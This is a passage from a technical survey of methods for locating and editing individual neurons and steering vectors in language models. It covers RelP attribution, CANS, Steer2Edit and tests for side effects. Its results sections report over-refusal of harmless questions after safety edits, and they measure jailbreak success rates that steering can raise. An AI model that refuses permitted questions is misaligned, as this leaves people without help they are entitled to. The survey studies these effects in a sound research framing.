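The estimate is exact if the output changes linearly with the activation, but it can be very wrong otherwise. Suppose the output rises by 1 as an activation goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. If the activation is 2, the gradient is 0, so the attribution is also 0, even though lowering the activation to 0 would reduce the output by 1.

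Integrated gradients deals with this by measuring the gradient at several points between v′ and v and taking the average:

attribution = (v − v′) × average gradient along the path from v′ to v

In the example, the gradient is 1 for half the path and 0 for the other half, so the average is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct. The method requires a separate backward pass for each point, and its results can be noisy in deep models.

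Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the ordinary gradient with a simplified one that needs only a single backward pass. The model makes its prediction as usual, but during the backward pass they treat several of its curved operations as multiplication by a constant:

- In the rescaling step before each block, the number that the stream is divided by stays fixed.
- In Swish, which multiplies z by a factor between 0 and 1, the factor stays fixed.
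- In attention, the pattern of how much each token draws on earlier ones stays fixed.
- Where two terms are multiplied together, as in a gated neuron, each gets half the usual gradient.

The last rule prevents double counting. The neuron from the first section has a gate value of 2, an input value of 1.7 and an activation of about 3. The fixed factor in Swish is about 0.88 at that gate value, so the activation is 0.88 × 2 × 1.7. Multiplying the gate and the input each by its gradient gives 3 for both, a total of 6, which is twice the actual activation. With the half rule, each gets 1.5, and the total is 3.

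RelP's developers compared its estimates with the measured effects of replacing activations, using 100 pairs of prompts in which a model must work out which of two people receives an object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the true effects, compared with 0.006 for the ordinary gradient. This test added up the effects within each layer, so it did not check single neurons. On a benchmark of how well methods find the important components of Llama 3.1, however, Arora and colleagues report the same average error, 0.08, for RelP and for the better of two ordinary-gradient baselines.

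RelP freezes the attention pattern, so it does not count any effect a neuron has by changing which earlier words a later layer attends to.

### A test on subject–verb agreement

Arora and colleagues, from Stanford University and the research organisation Transluce, applied RelP to individual neurons in a 2026 ICML paper. Their main test used subject–verb agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. For example, given "The secretaries near the cars", the model should assign a higher probability to "have" than to "has". For each of four sentence types, they ranked neurons using 300 pairs of sentences with singular and plural subjects, then tested the selected neurons on 40 other pairs.

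They call the selected neurons a circuit, and they judge it by two measures. Let m be the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. Then

faithfulness = (m with all other neurons averaged − m₀) / (m in the intact model − m₀)

completeness = (m with the circuit averaged − m₀) / (m in the intact model − m₀)

"Averaged" neurons are held at their average activations, and m₀ is the value of m when every neuron is averaged. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 5 in the intact model and 1 when every neuron is averaged. If m is 4.8 when only the circuit is left intact, faithfulness is (4.8 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.95. If m is 1.2 when only the circuit is averaged, completeness is (1.2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.05.

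Anyone editing a model needs to measure both the faithfulness and the completeness of a circuit. If two groups of neurons can each do the same job, a circuit containing only one group may be perfectly faithful, but suppressing it would not remove the ability because the other group could still do the job. The completeness score would show this.

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both measures. Integrated gradients, using ten backward passes, needed more neurons to do as well. The researchers count a neuron separately at each token position, so there may be fewer than 200 different neurons. Attention kept working normally, so these neurons do not handle agreement by themselves. Choosing between two verb forms in a fixed kind of sentence is also a much narrower ability than mathematics or coding.

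The result depends on measuring neurons before the down-projection, the matrix W₂. After it, each number in a layer's output mixes contributions from all the layer's neurons. Earlier studies that compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features had used these mixed numbers to represent neurons. When Arora and colleagues measured before the down-projection, the circuits were about 100 times smaller. Using RelP, they then closed the remaining gap between neurons and sparse autoencoders. They suggest that the location matters because the activation function acts on each hidden unit separately, which encourages features to line up with single units, and nothing similar happens after the down-projection. They found the same pattern in two Gemma 2 models.

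### From Dallas to Austin

The same researchers then studied how the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. This time they had no comparison prompts, so they measured attribution against a baseline of zero. They kept every neuron responsible for at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next words.

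For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. Using existing descriptions of what activates each one, the researchers picked 23 and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by a coefficient between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and the changes fitted the labels. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

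The researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and picked a coefficient for each group, so this is more of a demonstration than a test. They tested one neuron, number 8,079 in layer 23, more systematically, on all 50 questions in their set. For most of the questions, changing its coefficient between 0 and 2 could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state. So one neuron can have a large effect on the second step, from state to capital. The researchers did not measure what else the model uses this neuron for.

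Attribution alone cannot show whether a neuron is specific to one capability. Arora and colleagues had to remove 12 neurons by hand because they appeared in the circuits for every dataset, at many token positions. These neurons affect the answer, but they affect most other answers too. Suppressing them to remove knowledge of state capitals would probably damage the whole model. Excluding neurons that also have high attributions on general text, as MathNeuro does with its scores, would filter them out automatically.

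### Reading descriptions

One can also find neurons by searching existing descriptions of what they appear to do, without collecting any text or running the model. For OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote and scored explanations for every neuron in GPT-2, though OpenAI called them imperfect. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, released a database of descriptions for every neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B.

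Most descriptions of a neuron cover what activates it, so they can miss what it adds to the output, as happened with the "John" neuron. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the further example of a feature that activates on phrases about bidding and competition but makes the word "war" more likely, as in "bidding war".

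There is a quick way to see a neuron's direct effect on the next word:

word scores = W_U × LayerNorm(v)

Here v is the neuron's output vector, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and W_U is the matrix that converts the residual stream into a score for each token. The neuron promotes the highest-scoring tokens when its activation is positive. A slower method is to set the neuron to a high activation, run the model on ordinary text and see which tokens become more likely.

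Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how well descriptions of neurons, including 2,560 in Llama 3.1 8B, captured what activates a neuron and how it affects the model's output. In the first test, a language model wrote sentences that should activate a neuron according to its description, and the researchers checked whether they did. In the second, they amplified the neuron, and a judge model had to match the description to the resulting text. Descriptions based on inputs did better on the first test and descriptions based on outputs did better on the second, by margins of up to 30%. Combining the two kinds of description generally worked best.

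A search of neuron descriptions will miss some important neurons. Arora and colleagues found a neuron that contributes to addition when the answer ends in 7. Its description mentions years such as 2017 in texts about US presidents. This is reasonable, since the neuron does respond to years ending in 7, but nobody looking for arithmetic neurons would pick this one from its description.

A neuron's immediate surroundings can also be misleading. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. In the earliest layer, the neuron that contributes most to a prediction is at an earlier token more than half the time, so the words it promotes at its own position reveal little about its role. ADAG therefore uses attribution to trace which earlier words activate a neuron and which later words it makes more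 likely. It then groups neurons with similar patterns, and a language model labels the groups. For eight groups from the Dallas circuit, the automatic labels predicted the input patterns about as well as a human expert's labels (0.77 against 0.78, where 1 is perfect) and the output patterns better (0.81 against 0.65). *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates similar work with a simpler grouping method, which ignores a feature's layer and position in the text.

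Better labels still need to be tested by experiment. The ADAG researchers also studied a prompt that led Llama 3.1 8B to give dangerous advice about pills in 28% of responses. Setting a group of neurons labeled "medication safety deflection" to zero reduced that rate to 0%, although the label suggested the rate would rise.

### Choosing a method

The best method depends first on what text is available and whether the ability has an output that one can score.

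| Method | What it needs | Computation | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in averages | Task text and closely matched neutral text | Forward passes only | A first shortlist |
| LAPE | Text from several categories | Forward passes only | Languages, and other categories that switch neurons on and off |
| MathNeuro | Task examples and varied general text | Forward passes only | Broad skills, when avoiding side effects matters most |
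| RelP | Prompts with an output to score, ideally in matched pairs | One backward pass per batch of prompts | Narrow behaviours with short answers |
| Descriptions | An existing database | Almost none | Finding candidates and making sense of a selection |

Some researchers instead train a mask that learns which neurons to change, and CANS uses a gradient to set the scaling coefficients themselves.

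RelP with a subtraction step is the strongest of these options for removing an ability. RelP finds neurons that the answer depends on, and comparing their attributions on general text shows which ones the model also needs for other tasks. The completeness score gives an early sign of whether other neurons can compensate. If the ability has no short answer to score, as with writing style or multi-step reasoning, a MathNeuro-style comparison is easier to apply but produces more false positives.

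The neurons that could strengthen a weak ability may be inactive on the prompts that the model gets wrong. Attribution measured from zero is the activation times a gradient, so an inactive neuron gets a score of zero, even if switching it on would help. A search limited to those prompts may therefore miss the most useful neurons. It makes more sense to look for them on similar prompts that the model gets right, or to search by what neurons add to the output.

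## Choosing how strongly to change each neuron

The simplest method is to multiply the activation of every selected neuron by the same factor. Dai and colleagues zeroed or doubled every neuron they had linked to a fact, and *H-Neurons* uses one factor for all its selected neurons. But a single factor changes a neuron that is also important for grammar as much as one with hardly any other use.

Wu and colleagues measured what this can cost while testing CANS, their method for giving each neuron its own scaling coefficient. They used the H-Neurons procedure to find 68 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that are associated with false answers, then suppressed all 68 by the same factor. Capability here is the average score on three general tests, of instruction following, reasoning and knowledge:

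| Scaling coefficient | False answers | Capability | Capability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unmodified) | 17.75% | 73.07 | – |
| 0.75 | 12.00% | 71.46 | 1.61 |
| 0.5 | 6.75% | 68.35 | 4.72 |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 64.69 | 8.38 |
| 0 | 0.25% | 55.65 | 17.42 |

Lowering the multiplier from 1 to 0.75 removes a third of the false answers and reduces capability by 1.6 points. Lowering it from 0.25 to 0 removes far fewer and reduces capability by 9 points. The capability loss grows roughly with the square of the change, so changing many neurons a little should do less damage than changing a few neurons a lot.

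Giving each neuron its own factor does not help if the factors ignore side effects. AurA, an earlier method for reducing toxic language, suppresses each neuron according to how well its activation separates unwanted text from acceptable text. When Wu and colleagues applied it to harmful requests, Llama 3 8B stopped carrying them out altogether, but its capability score fell from 68.87 to 12.25, leaving it barely able to follow any instructions.

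### Estimating the benefit

CANS starts from responses written by the unmodified model. To make a model refuse harmful requests, Wu and colleagues collected 256 of its refusals and marked the words that signal refusal, such as "not ethical". For toxicity, they marked the offensive words in 500 responses. For false answers, they marked the correct answer in 133 responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 108 from Qwen3-4B. The edit should increase P, the average log-probability of these target words. If the goal is to make the words rarer, the sign of P is reversed.

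For each neuron j, the method needs the rate at which P changes with the neuron's scaling coefficient αⱼ:

gⱼ = average over examples of Σ (activation × gradient of P with respect to the activation)

The sum runs over the tokens of the prompt and the response. This is the attribution from the previous section with a baseline of zero. It handles negative activations correctly because it measures the effect of scaling an activation rather than raising it, so a neuron that promotes "unethical" through negative activations still gets a positive g. As with any such attribution, inactive neurons get a g of zero, so CANS does not change them.

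For small changes, the total benefit is approximately Σ gⱼ(αⱼ − 1).

### Estimating the cost

Wu and colleagues estimate side effects by how much an edit changes the model's predictions on general text. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

KL = Σ p log(p / q)

Here p is the original model's probability for a continuation of some text, q is the edited model's probability for it, and the sum covers all possible continuations. The result is zero if both models assign the same probability to every continuation. For scale, the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 60% of the time is about 0.02.

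Nobody could measure this for every combination of hundreds of thousands of coefficients, so CANS uses an approximation. The divergence is at its minimum when every coefficient is 1. Near a minimum a curve is flat, so the first term that matters is the square of the change, which fits the pattern in the table above. For each neuron, the size of that term depends on its Fisher information:

Fⱼ = average of (rate at which a continuation's log-probability changes with αⱼ)²

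To calculate it, the researchers had the unmodified model write four continuations of up to 64 tokens for each of a set of Wikipedia passages. The squaring matters because amplifying a neuron may make half of the continuations more likely and the other half less likely. The average without squaring would then be zero, even though the neuron affects all of them.

The estimated cost of an edit is

cost = ½ Σ (Fⱼ + λ)(αⱼ − 1)²

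The constant λ, known as damping, prevents very large changes to neurons whose F is close to zero. Wu and colleagues set it to the median F. Half of all neurons therefore have an F + λ between λ and 2λ, so differences in F matter mainly among the half that are more disruptive to change.

### Dividing a budget among neurons

CANS looks for the coefficients that bring the greatest benefit while keeping the cost within a budget, ε. At the best solution, a little more spending must bring the same return on every neuron, since otherwise it would pay to move some of the budget from one neuron to another. Changing neuron j slightly more adds benefit at the rate gⱼ and cost at the rate (Fⱼ + λ)(αⱼ − 1). The ratio of the two is the same for all neurons only if αⱼ − 1 is proportional to gⱼ / (Fⱼ + λ). The budget then determines how large the changes are:

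αⱼ = 1 + √(2ε / S) × gⱼ / (Fⱼ + λ)

S = Σ gₖ² / (Fₖ + λ), summed over all neurons

Suppose there are only two neurons. Both have a g of 0.4, their damped costs are 1 and 4, and the budget is 0.02. Then

S = 0.16 / 1 + 0.16 / 4 = 0.2

√(2 × 0.02 / 0.2) ≈ 0.447

α₁ = 1 + 0.447 × 0.4 / 1 ≈ 1.179

α₂ = 1 + 0.447 × 0.4 / 4 ≈ 1.045

The two neurons help equally, but changing the first disturbs general text less, so CANS changes it four times as much. The total disturbance is ½ × (1 × 0.179² + 4 × 0.045²) ≈ 0.02, which equals the budget.

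The estimated benefit is 0.4 × (0.179 + 0.045) ≈ 0.089. If both neurons shared one coefficient, the same budget would allow a coefficient of 1.089 and a benefit of 0.072, about a fifth less. Zeroing the second neuron would require ½ × 4 × 1² = 2, a hundred times the budget.

Because of the square root, quadrupling the budget only doubles the changes. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) uses the same square-root rule to set the strength of a single steering vector.

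The formula can still produce extreme coefficients. At the largest budgets for Qwen3-4B, some differed from 1 by as much as 20.57 for harmful requests and 42.25 for toxicity. For these two behaviours, Wu and colleagues therefore clip every coefficient to between 0.25 and 1.75, which affects at most 0.352% of neurons. Clipping cannot increase the estimated use of the budget, but it leaves part of the budget unused, which a more thorough method would reallocate to other neurons. The last step is to multiply the coefficients into the down-projection matrix.

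### What CANS achieved

Wu and colleagues tested two models on each behaviour. For safety, they used 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, without any tricks to get round the model's refusals. For toxicity, they sampled 25 continuations of each of 600 prompts and counted the prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation. For false answers, they used 400 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions.

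The table gives the rate of the unwanted behaviour, followed by capability. The "one factor" column is a control that scales the 8,000 neurons with the most useful gradients (1,000 for false answers) by the same factor. For CANS and this control, the figures are from the setting that reduced the behaviour most.

| Behaviour and model | Unmodified | CANS | One factor | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
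| Harmful requests, Qwen3-4B | 15.50% / 74.48 | 1.75% / 73.37 | 1.50% / 71.55 | 8.00% / 74.12 |
| Harmful requests, Llama 3 8B | 14.00% / 68.87 | 1.00% / 65.31 | 1.25% / 60.31 | 2.75% / 65.07 |
| Toxicity, Qwen3-4B | 19.17% / 74.48 | 1.00% / 74.96 | 4.33% / 72.77 | 4.50% / 73.91 |
| Toxicity, Llama 2 7B | 37.33% / 36.48 | 16.50% / 37.89 | 17.00% / 36.15 | 17.83% / 34.64 |
| False answers, Qwen3-4B | 32.50% / 74.79 | 29.75% / 74.90 | 30.00% / 74.39 | 28.75% / 73.48 |
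| False answers, Llama 3.1 8B | 17.75% / 73.07 | 0.75% / 73.01 | 3.25% / 68.77 | 12.00% / 71.53 |

On Qwen3-4B, CANS cut the number of harmful requests that succeeded from 62 to 7 and lowered capability by 1.11 points. The three capability tests have about 1,650 questions between them, so a one-point difference could be due to chance. The larger differences are more convincing. On Llama 3 8B, the single factor achieved nearly the same refusal rate as CANS but lowered capability by 8.56 points, compared with 3.56 for CANS.

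Comparing every method at its strongest setting makes some of the alternatives look worse than they are. When Wu and colleagues used a milder factor of 1.4 on Qwen3-4B, 2.25% of harmful requests succeeded and capability was 73.48, almost the same as with CANS. In that case, most of the improvement came from choosing neurons by their gradients, and individual coefficients added little. The fine-tuning figures depend on when the researchers stopped training, which they did once the model had either less capability or less of the unwanted behaviour than the CANS model.

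The budget controls how strong the intervention is, for at least some behaviours. Raising it from about 0.021 to 1.67 on Qwen3-4B lowered the success rate of harmful requests from 10.00% to 1.75%, while capability fell by another 0.68 points. The budget covers a whole continuation, so 1.67 spread over 64 tokens is about 0.026 per token.

False answers are harder to reduce. No method cut them much on Qwen3-4B, and larger budgets did not always help. They fell sharply on Llama 3.1 8B, but this may partly reflect caution, because TruthfulQA counts "I don't know" as truthful and Wu and colleagues' training examples include that phrase as a target to promote. Their measure doesn't record how informative the answers were.

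### When the estimates fail

CANS relies on two approximations of the model near its original state, a straight line for the benefit and a quadratic curve for the cost. To check them, Wu and colleagues halved the activations of 8,000 neurons at a time and found that nearly all the predicted effects were within 20% of the measured ones. However, the actual edits change every neuron at once, and the coefficients for false answers have no upper limit.

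The true divergence can therefore exceed the budget. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026), which uses the same kind of estimate for steering vectors, notes that the true value can be higher or lower than the quadratic estimate. A guaranteed limit is possible but may be too strict to be useful. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) derives an upper bound on the divergence and uses it to set the strength of a vector meant to shorten a model's reasoning. When another group tried this on Qwen3-4B-Thinking with a budget of 0.001, the reasoning on a set of maths problems grew from 6,675 to 6,715 tokens. This may be due as much to the tiny budget as to the bound.

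CANS also treats each neuron's side effects as separate. Two neurons may disturb the same predictions, and changing both then has a larger side effect than the sum of their separate effects. The full Fisher matrix includes an extra entry for each pair of neurons to account for this. If the entry for the pair in the worked example were 1.5, it would add 1.5 × 0.179 × 0.045 ≈ 0.012 to the total side effect, raising it to 0.032, which is 60% over the limit. A negative entry would reduce the total.

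For Llama 3.1 8B, the full matrix would have about 210 billion entries, which is why CANS keeps only the diagonal. The full matrix is more manageable for steering vectors, since the residual stream has only a few thousand dimensions. *FishBack* (2026) accounts for the interactions when choosing a steering direction. In tests on verb forms in the early and middle layers of two 8B models, ordinary steering caused 1.8 to 3.6 times as much disturbance as FishBack for the same change in the target concept. CANS probably loses something by ignoring interactions, but these figures don't measure how much.

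Finally, the target words have to be a good stand-in for the behaviour. In tests that scaled different groups of neurons, changes in the words' log-probability explained 92.7% of the variation in safety and 97.8% in toxicity. Even so, an edit can make "I cannot" more likely and "I apologize" less likely, so a score based on only one of these phrases would give a wrong estimate of how often the model refuses. The method is less suited to behaviours without characteristic words, such as careful reasoning.

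### Turning a steering vector into edits

*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a steering vector to decide how much to edit each neuron and each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block). Ordinary steering instead uses the vector to push the residual stream by the same amount at every token.

For neurons, they first average the output of an MLP block over responses that show the desired behaviour, then subtract its average over responses that do not. This gives a steering vector v for the block. They then measure how closely each neuron's average contribution points in that direction:

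alignment = cos(v, average activation × output vector)

The alignment is between −1 and 1. The strength of the edit is

strength = max(|alignment| − ρβ, 0) / (ρ(1 − β))

where ρ limits the overall size of the edits and β, between 0 and 1, controls how few components receive one. If ρ is 0.4 and β is 0.75, the cut-off is 0.3. A neuron with an alignment of 0.35 gets a strength of 0.5, one with 0.31 gets 0.1, and one with 0.25 stays as it was.

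The edit normalises v to length 1, multiplies it by the strength, and adds the result to the neuron's output vector. If the neuron's average activation is negative, the edit subtracts the result instead, so either way the neuron's average contribution moves towards the desired behaviour. Unlike scaling, this changes the output vector's direction. The neuron still responds to the same inputs, but it now also acts like a steering vector that switches on and off with the neuron.

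Sun and colleagues tested the method on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Llama 2 7B refused 88.2% of them after editing, up from 49.9%, but its average accuracy on three general tests fell from 35.5% to 28.0%. It also refused 66.4% of harmless questions that looked risky, up from 60.1%. When ordinary steering produced about the same rate of needless refusals, the model refused only 60.5% of the jailbreaks.

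The side effects varied widely between models. In Llama 2 70B, refusals rose from 66.6% to 97.0% and accuracy fell from 51.8% to 35.7%. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which also processes images, refusals rose from 73.9% to 98.2% and accuracy hardly changed.

We can learn little about neurons from these results, because the safety edits were mostly to attention heads. Neurons mattered more for the length of a model's reasoning. Making small edits to many neurons shortened Qwen3-4B-Thinking's reasoning on maths problems from 6,675 tokens to 4,045. Sun and colleagues say its accuracy stayed comparable, but one of their control experiments casts doubt on this. A variant of the method that left the model with longer reasoning scored 67.5% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 44.4% for the main version.

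Other control experiments show that the result is sensitive to the rule for setting strength. Removing the cut-off meant that every component received some edit, and Llama 3 8B's accuracy on general tests fell to zero. Using raw sizes instead of alignments let the layers with the largest outputs dominate, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking reasoned for an average of 21 tokens and got almost nothing right.

Unlike CANS, Steer2Edit has no term for the harm an edit does to general text. The researchers discarded settings that produced gibberish on 20 simple prompts, then ranked the rest by how well they achieved the target behaviour. This may explain some of the large losses in accuracy. For comparison, they tried a cruder method on Llama 2 7B, multiplying 100 selected units in the feed-forward blocks by 6. The model then refused 77.2% of jailbreaks, with an accuracy of 30.2%. Steer2Edit's more careful allocation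 gave a refusal rate 11 points higher and an accuracy about 2 points lower.

### Why strength is not a simple dial

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses steering mathematically in a simplified model and then tests eleven real ones. It finds that as the strength rises, most words become more likely up to a peak, then less likely, so more strength does not always produce more of the same behaviour.

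The peak occurs because words compete for probability. Suppose that a vector for joy raises the score of "happy" by 1 for each unit of strength and the score of "ecstatic" by 2, and doesn't change the scores of other words. If "happy" starts with a probability of 2% and "ecstatic" with 0.01%, a strength of 4 raises "happy" to about 46%. At a strength of 8, "ecstatic" reaches about 94% and "happy" falls to about 6%. The total probability of joyful words rises throughout, but the model increasingly repeats one of them.

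At very high strengths, the added vector is much larger than everything else in the residual stream. The final rescaling step keeps only its direction, so the model's output no longer depends on the prompt. The loss of general performance therefore grows with the square of the strength only at first, then levels off. The same should happen with a very strongly amplified neuron, so a quadratic penalty like the one in CANS would not describe the loss in that case.

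One direction can even produce different behaviours at different strengths. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector to produce four behaviours, such as writing with negative sentiment, each at a different strength. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each produced one behaviour but whose sum produced an unrelated third behaviour.

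Hewitt designed these vectors to behave this way, so they show that the behavior is possible, not that it is typical. Researchers get most of their vectors by averaging, and a neuron's output vector comes from ordinary training. Hewitt replies that nobody has given a good definition of a "natural" vector that would exclude the counterexamples. For neuron editing, a test at one strength is therefore weak evidence about another, and two edits that work separately may not work together. Wu and colleagues applied CANS to Llama 3.1 8B three times, for false answers, toxicity and harmful requests. They partly allowed for this problem by recalculating the gradients on the already edited model each time, though they reused the original side-effect estimates. Three rounds of CANS reduced the model's capability less than three rounds of fine-tuning did.

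Pushing a single neuron hard can also have strange effects. Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed* added or subtracted the output vector of each of the model's 442,368 neurons, one at a time, and asked, "Who are you?" It began with a push 1.25 times as long as a typical residual stream vector at that neuron's layer, which is far stronger than doubling a normal activation. If the reply was incoherent, the study tried again at 1, 0.75 and finally 0.5 times that length.

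In 34,220 of 884,736 cases, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. One neuron in layer 7 made it answer "I am a smallpox virus." The project needed 1,891,603 replies. Each case allowed at most three retries, so at least 38% of cases must have produced an incoherent reply at full strength.

The project used only one question, and a neuron that produces a virus there may do something else in another conversation. Another language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, judged the replies, and no human checked its labels. Under strong pushes, merely processing the prompts in different batches changed about a third of replies. Clear personas were more stable, and 536 of 580 appeared again when rerun.

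Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength at which the model visibly breaks down, for example by putting nearly all its probability on a few words or by ignoring the prompt, and then searching below it for the strength that produces the most of the desired behaviour without losing more than a fixed amount of quality. The best strength varies between prompts, so a value tuned on one kind of text may be too weak or too strong for another.

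## Testing whether an edit changed only what was intended

Searching for the best strength requires a way to tell a good edit from a bad one. A lower score on the target ability isn't enough, since wrecking the whole model would also achieve that. Six tests, run in this order, rule out the main alternative explanations:

| Test | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| 1. The target ability, on examples not used to find the neurons | The edit has no effect, or works only on the examples used to design it |
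| 2. Unrelated abilities | The edit damages the model in general |
| 3. The same edit on matched random neurons | Any edit of this size would have the same effect |
| 4. Reworded prompts and new kinds of prompt | The edit works only for one form of words |
| 5. Long outputs | The text falls apart after the first few words |
| 6. Prompting and ordinary fine-tuning | A simpler method would do as well |

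A model that passes all six tests may still have the knowledge in a hidden form. Studies of knowledge removal therefore add a relearning test, in which researchers briefly retrain the model to see whether the knowledge comes back quickly.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers zero 500 neurons to remove a model's knowledge of chemistry (the numbers here are invented). Its accuracy on open-ended chemistry questions falls from 60% to 10%, and its accuracy on a general test falls from 70% to 68%. When they instead zero 500 random neurons in the same layers, accuracy on the chemistry questions falls from 60% to 58%.

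Suppressing the selected neurons lowered the chemistry score by 50 points, and suppressing random ones lowered it by 2, so about 48 points of the drop depend on which neurons the researchers chose. The drop on the general test may be noise. If that test has 1,000 questions, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2 points. The researchers can conclude that the model relies on these neurons for chemistry questions of this kind, and much less for what the general test covers. They can't rule out that other neurons also store chemistry knowledge, or that the edit damaged abilities outside the general test.

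Now suppose that the random edit lowers the chemistry score by 40 points, from 60% to 20%. Only 10 of the 50 points then depend on the choice of neurons, and almost any edit of this size would greatly lower the chemistry score. If the random edit also leaves the general score near 68%, the chemistry edit appears selective because chemistry questions are more easily disrupted than the general test. With 100 chemistry questions, the 10-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points, and another random set of neurons might lower the score more than the first.

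In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained steering vectors that make a model mention a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and measured the side effects for 50 concepts. When they added the vectors at every token, the accuracy of Gemma 2 2B on school maths problems fell from 79.0% to 10.7%, while its score on a short version of MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 54.0% to 41.5%. Someone who saw only these scores might think the vectors targeted maths. Prompting the model to mention the same concepts lowered its maths score only to 61.0%, so most of the damage came from the steering method rather than from having to mention a concept.

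### Why a steady MMLU score is weak evidence

MMLU is the most common test of unrelated abilities. It has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and its format makes it insensitive to several kinds of damage:

- A model that guesses among four options gets 25% right. In Bao and colleagues' experiment, Gemma 2 2B started only 29 points above that level and lost 12.5 of them, or 43% of what it had to lose.
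- The model only has to choose a letter, so it can score well even if it can no longer write a coherent paragraph or carry out ten steps of reasoning.
- The average can hide a narrow loss. If accuracy in one subject falls by 40 points and the subjects count equally, the total falls by 0.7 points.
- The questions don't cover safety, tone or honesty.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) gives an example of the last problem. Steering typically changed accuracy on MMLU and a trivia test by less than 5%, but it made jailbreaks succeed more often. Such side effects seem to be common. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tested three models and found that steering one behaviour had a statistically significant effect on another in 33–50% of pairs, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. In Gemma 3 4B, steering the model's initiative changed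 36 other behaviours, while steering its detection of harmful intent changed only 9. Random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007, compared with about 0.2 for a typical significant effect, so the side effects came from the specific directions used.

A side-effect test should also apply the edit exactly as it will be used, because the results can depend on which tokens are steered. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026), the new method and the older ones did comparably on MMLU when the researchers steered only the last token of the prompt. When they steered every token, the outputs from the best older methods degenerated into fragments of web addresses.

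MMLU is sometimes more sensitive to damage than other benchmarks. It was the most sensitive of three in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), where one way of steering Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty lowered the model's MMLU score by 16 points. A large drop on MMLU is therefore good evidence of damage, but a steady score is only weak evidence that an edit did none. Adding multi-step problems with free-form answers, a safety test, and tests of abilities close to the target would give better coverage. For a chemistry edit, biology is a more stringent test than history. Edits can also harm distant abilities, as when amplifying arithmetic neurons made GPT-2 worse at poetry.

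### Choosing the random neurons

A random edit is a fair comparison only if it matches the real one in everything except the choice of neurons. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) does this well. For each neuron linked to a language, the researchers moved its activation from its average in that language to its average in other languages. They then picked the same number of random neurons from the same layers and shifted their activations just as far, relative to each neuron's usual variation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the random edit did only about 1% as much damage to the target language as the real edit, and it damaged the other languages as much as the target, so it was not selective.

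Other studies match the comparison neurons on different properties. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes a small group of "keystone" neurons without which a model stops working. To check whether large weights alone explained this, the researchers also removed the same number of neurons with unusually large weights. This made the model worse but did not cause the same collapse.

A single random set is not enough. If the selected neurons were no more special than a random set, they would still do the most damage out of k + 1 sets with a probability of

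1 / (k + 1)

where k is the number of random sets. With 3 random sets this is 25%, and it takes 19 to reach the usual standard of 5%. A hundredfold difference, as in the language study, is convincing with fewer. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) used 320 random sets and found that only 8 of the 16 neuron groups it tested did more damage than every one of them at the end of training. A few of the random sets happened to contain neurons that the whole model depends on, and a small sample could easily miss these or be distorted by them.

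Another useful control is to ablate neurons that matter for a different ability. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) used this control in Qwen2.5 32B. In every domain it tested, ablating the domain's own neurons lowered accuracy more than ablating neurons from other domains. The result held whether the researchers replaced activations with zero, an average or values from a different input.

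### New wording and longer answers

For edits to facts, researchers have standard measures of how far a change spreads. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, used three of them. Suppose an edit is meant to make a model complete "Paris is located in" with "Italy". The first measure is

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

where p is the probability of the new answer. If p rises from 0.02 to 0.51, the score is 0.49 / 0.98 = 0.5. The paraphrase score applies the same formula to rewordings such as "Paris is situated in", where the answer should change as well. The neighbourhood score uses related prompts such as "Marseille is located in", where it should stay the same. An edit with a high rewrite score and a low paraphrase score has changed the response to one sentence more than it has changed the fact.

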